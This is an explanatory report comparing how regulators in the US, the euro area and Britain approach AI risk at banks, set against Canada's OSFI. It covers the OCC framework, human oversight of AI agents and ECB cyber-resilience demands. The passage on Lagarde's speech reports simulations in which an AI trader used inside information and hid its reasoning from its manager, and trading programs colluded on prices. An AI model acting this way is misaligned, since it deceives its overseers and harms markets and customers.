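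## What regulators in other countries have done

Regulators in the United States, the euro area and Britain largely share OSFI's view that AI makes existing risks worse, but they ask very different things of banks. In the fall of 2026, the European Central Bank (ECB) was reportedly collecting plans from banks, with a fixed deadline. The main US regulator of national banks told those banks that its new AI framework set no expectations for them.

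### The US framework for "Super Intelligence"

On November 4, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The OCC took the term from an executive order published on October 2. It covers everything US law previously called artificial intelligence, including a bank's ordinary chatbot, plus the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of those technologies. Researchers normally use the word for AI far more capable than any human.

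The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, since separate OCC guidance covers other models. It has 16 components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The table applies them to a hypothetical agent that refunds customers' fees.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | The agent may refund up to $100 but may not change account details |
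| Risk | What happens if it gets something wrong | A fault could send out thousands of wrong refunds overnight |
| Control | What prevents unauthorized or unsafe actions | A separate program blocks any refund above the limit |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who answers for it | A named manager reviews each day's refunds |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Staff can stop the agent and issue refunds by hand |
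| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Auditors regularly try to obtain a refund they are not owed |

Most of this would be familiar to a bank that had read OSFI's July bulletin. However, the OCC's resilience pillar also covers outside agents that interact with a bank through the bank's own channels, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). One example would be a customer's AI assistant that moves deposits. The AGILE framework from OSFI's workshops offers little guidance on such agents.

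### Risk tiers and human oversight

The OCC's main principle is that a bank could tighten its controls as the possible harm from an AI agent grows. The technology's sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps employees draft internal documents.

The framework includes an illustrative method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. Morrison Foerster lists factors a bank may weigh, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, how much the AI does without human involvement, how sensitive its data are and what it has permission to do. Two agents could run on the same model and still belong in different tiers. An employee can correct a bad reply suggested by an agent that helps with customers' emails before sending it, but a mistake by an agent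 that sends wire transfers may be impossible to undo.

OSFI's Guideline E-23 also asks institutions to consider autonomy and the effect on customers when they rate a model's risk, but it includes the model's complexity as well. The OCC's and OSFI's approaches would probably give similar results for most AI agents. They could differ on a simple program that can move a lot of money, which the OCC's approach would be more likely to rank among the riskiest.

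The OCC distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a "human on the loop", the AI acts without prior approval, but a person monitors it and has the authority and practical ability to intervene.

The choice between them depends largely on cost. Suppose an agent makes 2,000 payments a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one. Approving them all would take about 67 hours a day, or more than eight full-time employees. If monitoring software flags 2% of payments, one employee can check those 40 in 80 minutes.

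If ten payments a day are wrong and the software flags only eight, the other two leave the bank. That may be acceptable for $50 refunds but not for $1 million transfers. The bank could require approval for every payment above $10,000 and monitor the rest, which fits the OCC's suggestion that oversight depend on the consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume of the work. An employee who sees an alarm after 20 minutes also has no "practical ability" to control an agent that finishes in seconds.

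### How much force the US framework has

The framework formally sets no enforceable standards for banks, and the OCC does not expect them to use it to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to define a separate risk appetite for it (the amount of AI risk their boards will accept).

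Banks will probably prepare for the questions in the framework. Morrison Foerster told its clients that it indicates what examiners may consider, including testing, suppliers and human oversight. A bank that cannot tell an examiner how it would suspend a faulty payment agent has a problem under ordinary operational risk rules, whatever the framework's status.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, concluded that US regulators' earlier document on model risk was legally a rule, although they had called it guidance, according to an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The article supported exempting large language models from that guidance, because it was written for more predictable statistical models, but warned against leaving nothing in its place.

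The new framework fills part of that gap for examiners, but it is much less help to a bank that wants to know in advance how much testing is enough. A Canadian bank has more requirements to meet, but it is in a somewhat better position because E-23 covers language models and OSFI has explained how it expects institutions to review them.

### Lagarde's speech and the euro area

In *Where AI risks meet* (2026), an October 1 speech, ECB President Christine Lagarde described AI as a test of whether regulators can see risks building up across many institutions at once. She also chairs the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole. Nearly nine in ten significant euro area banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026), an October 2 report on the speech. The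 ECB directly supervises these "significant" banks, which are mostly the largest ones.

The figure measures how many banks use generative AI, but not how much they depend on it. A bank that uses it only to summarize meetings counts the same as one that uses it to assess loans. Lagarde said most current uses involved limited autonomy. In a survey this year, 5% of asset managers said they had given AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades.

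Anadolu Ajansı's *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı*, a Turkish news report, groups the AI risks named by European Central Bank President Christine Lagarde into financial markets, cyber resilience and geopolitics.

On markets, Lagarde shared the concern of OSFI's workshop participants that similar models could react to a shock in the same way. She also raised the risk of dishonest trading. In one simulation, an AI model acting as a trader used inside information and then hid its reasoning from its manager. In another, trading programs learned to collude without communicating. For example, two programs might each learn that the other will match any better price it offers customers, so both keep their prices high. These experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not how common it would be in a market with surveillance and penalties.

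She noted that the latest models had completed all 32 steps of a simulated cyberattack, while models from late 2025 could complete only some of them. As an example of geopolitical risk, she cited the US order in June that led Anthropic to withdraw two models. According to the Brussels Times, she said Europe regained access to the general-use model after some weeks, but access to the other remained limited to organizations vetted by the US government. Canada's banks could lose access in the same way, though OSFI's bulletins treat the loss of a supplier mainly as a problem for each institution to plan for.

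European authorities began acting before the speech. On July 7, the ESRB issued a formal warning about frontier AI and called on the EU to build up its "capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy" (Roux, 2026, *Frontier AI risks should be addressed in EU finance supervision, watchdog warns*). The ESRB was especially concerned about payment and settlement systems, whose failure could stop banks from paying one another. It wanted operators to review their cyber defences thoroughly and supervisors to ensure the systems were protected (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026, *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions*).

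In a separate note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the ESRB acknowledged that data on real-world use were limited but found that the available evidence consistently showed that frontier models can discover many serious flaws. It did not tie its policy options to any one model.

The ESRB can only issue warnings and recommendations, but the ECB can give banks orders. In July, the ECB wrote to the significant banks about frontier AI. It had also tested 109 banks against a cyberattack, according to Stan (2026) in *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises*, which also reports that Lagarde called for international AI governance modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. Her proposal goes well beyond anything OSFI has proposed.

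Lagarde was still concerned in November, when she called cyber threats amplified by AI her biggest immediate worry for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). The European Banking Authority, which writes common standards for EU banks, recommended stronger defences and better recovery planning.

### Britain's joint statement

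In May, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber risk. They asked firms to rank and fix software flaws quickly and in large numbers, using automation where necessary, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bank of England, FCA and Treasury Raise Alarm Over Frontier AI*. They also said firms should be able to track and manage the outside software they use, including open-source code, which may have no supplier to fix it.

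The authorities encouraged firms to consider AI-enabled defences that can work as fast as the attacks. For advice on response and recovery, they referred firms to practices they had published in October 2025, according to FinTech Global's *UK regulators warn firms on AI-driven cyber risks* (2026). Their statement is very similar to OSFI's April bulletin in content and method, because the authorities and OSFI both rely on familiar security work and ask institutions to do it faster.

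### Reuters' report on closer scrutiny

On October 13, five days after OSFI's October outlook, Reuters reported that banking regulators were increasing their scrutiny of AI (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. Reuters also reported that the ECB and the Bank of England were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

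The ECB had given banks until the end of October to submit detailed plans for dealing with AI-related cyber threats, according to Business AM's *Les autorités de surveillance financières européennes et américaines s'inquiètent des risques* (2026), a Belgian summary of the Reuters report. Banks also had to list all the AI they used, including systems from outside suppliers, so that the ECB could check whether the banks could shut those systems down and restart them safely. British supervisors were encouraging large banks to consider backup systems separate from their main networks.

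An intruder who controls a bank's main network may also be able to damage backups stored on it. If the bank has a separate backup with its own passwords and connections, it can keep making essential payments while it rebuilds its other systems. However, the bank has to pay for, update and test a second system it may never use.

Reuters relied on six unnamed people, with only two or three supporting its main claims about each region. The account is still plausible because it fits regulators' public actions. The ECB had written to banks in July, and three weeks after the Reuters report the OCC published a framework that covers human control and the suspension of faulty agents. The questions about Chinese technology are harder to check. Reuters also quoted an unnamed executive at a large European bank who feared major damage to banks and markets within six months, but one banker's opinion is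 weak evidence about timing.

Anand and colleagues mention the Hugging Face break-in and an attack on South Korean banks among the incidents behind the scrutiny. The security company CrowdStrike believed that a person in China had probably used a Chinese-developed AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code in the attack on the banks. If so, regulators no longer have to rely on simulations to argue that criminals will use AI agents against banks.

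### Where Canada fits

In their September paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Crisanto and colleagues discuss the threat from frontier AI and how authorities have responded. The responses fall into five broad kinds: advisories, supervisory reviews, testing, information sharing and new rules.

| Response | Canada | United States | Euro area | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories | OSFI's bulletins in April and July | A framework for examiners, with no expectations for banks | ESRB warning and ECB letters in July | Joint statement in May |
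| Supervisory reviews | Planned reviews of cyber defences | Questions about AI agents, control and Chinese technology (Reuters) | Plans due by the end of October and lists of all AI in use (Reuters) | Pressure to improve recovery plans (Reuters) |
| Testing | Cyber tests based on intelligence about real attackers | Examiners may consider how banks test their AI | A cyberattack test of 109 banks | The AI Security Institute's tests of the models themselves |
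| Information sharing | Meetings on Mythos with banks and the Bank of Canada | Officials' April meeting with Wall Street executives | The ESRB's call for a coordinated response | A standing group of authorities and firms |
| New rules | A safety code under consideration | None in the OCC framework | None in the ECB's reported requests | A preference for working with banks (Reuters) |

Canada has acted under every heading except new rules, where it has only suggested minimum standards for banks' AI. The table lists no such proposal for the other three.

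The five kinds are hard to rank from weak to strong, because a supervisor who demands a plan by October 31 and reads it may change a bank's behaviour more than a rule that takes effect in 2030. By that measure, the ECB has probably put more immediate pressure on its banks than OSFI has, at least in public.

OSFI emailed institutions about Mythos on April 29, weeks before the British statement, about ten weeks before the ESRB's warning and six months before the OCC's framework. It also published its bulletin on AI agents in July, almost four months before the OCC addressed them in its framework. OSFI has not published how many institutions acted on its advice.

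Other regulators have gone further than OSFI on planning for failure. OSFI's July bulletin has no separate measure on shutting down an AI system, while the ECB reportedly wants to know that banks can safely switch systems off and on again. British supervisors have raised the idea of completely separate backup systems for large banks, whereas OSFI, in its April bulletin, asks more generally for realistic tests of backups and recovery. OSFI may have made similar demands in its confidential letters to institutions, so this comparison is more reliable for what regulators have said publicly than for what they tell individual banks.

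### Differences in law and differences in judgment

Differences in law explain some of the gap between Canada and Europe. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has let European authorities directly oversee technology companies they designate as critical to finance. British law allows similar oversight. OSFI can question a bank about its cloud supplier, but it has no comparable power over the supplier. Many participants in OSFI's October 2025 workshop wanted legislation on AI suppliers, which only Parliament can pass.

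The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It mainly aims to protect the people being assessed, so OSFI would not be the natural body to enforce a Canadian equivalent. But OSFI supervises insurers as well as banks, while the OCC supervises only banks, so a single OSFI code could cover both an AI agent that refuses a disability claim and one that approves a loan.

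OSFI can act on a bank's own weak cyber defences under its 2023 mandate on integrity and security, without a new law.

The contrast with the United States comes more from policy. The OCC wrote that AI can "introduce, amplify or modify" risks in existing categories, which is close to OSFI's position in the October outlook, but the two regulators draw different conclusions. The OCC supports the "reasonable adoption" of AI, in line with the executive order, and even used AI to help prepare its framework, which a person then reviewed and approved.

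PYMNTS's *OCC and FDIC Set New Test for Unsafe Bank Practices* reports that Comptroller Jonathan Gould has argued that "check-the-box compliance" can distract examiners and bankers from financial risks that could cause a bank to fail. Superintendent Peter Routledge shares some of that concern but is still considering a minimum standard for AI.

The OCC has removed reputation risk from its examinations, according to The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies*, while OSFI lists it among the four risks that frontier AI amplifies. The difference may be small when an AI failure frightens depositors, because a US examiner can still treat the loss of deposits as a liquidity risk. It is larger when an embarrassing chatbot loses a bank some goodwill but little money, because an OSFI supervisor could raise that as a risk to the bank's reputation, while an OCC examiner would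 need another reason to pursue it.

Regulators' concerns about foreign technology also depend on where they are. US regulators reportedly ask banks about Chinese technology, while Lagarde worries about dependence on both American and Chinese models. Canada's position is closer to Europe's, because its banks also lost access to Anthropic's models in June on a foreign government's orders.
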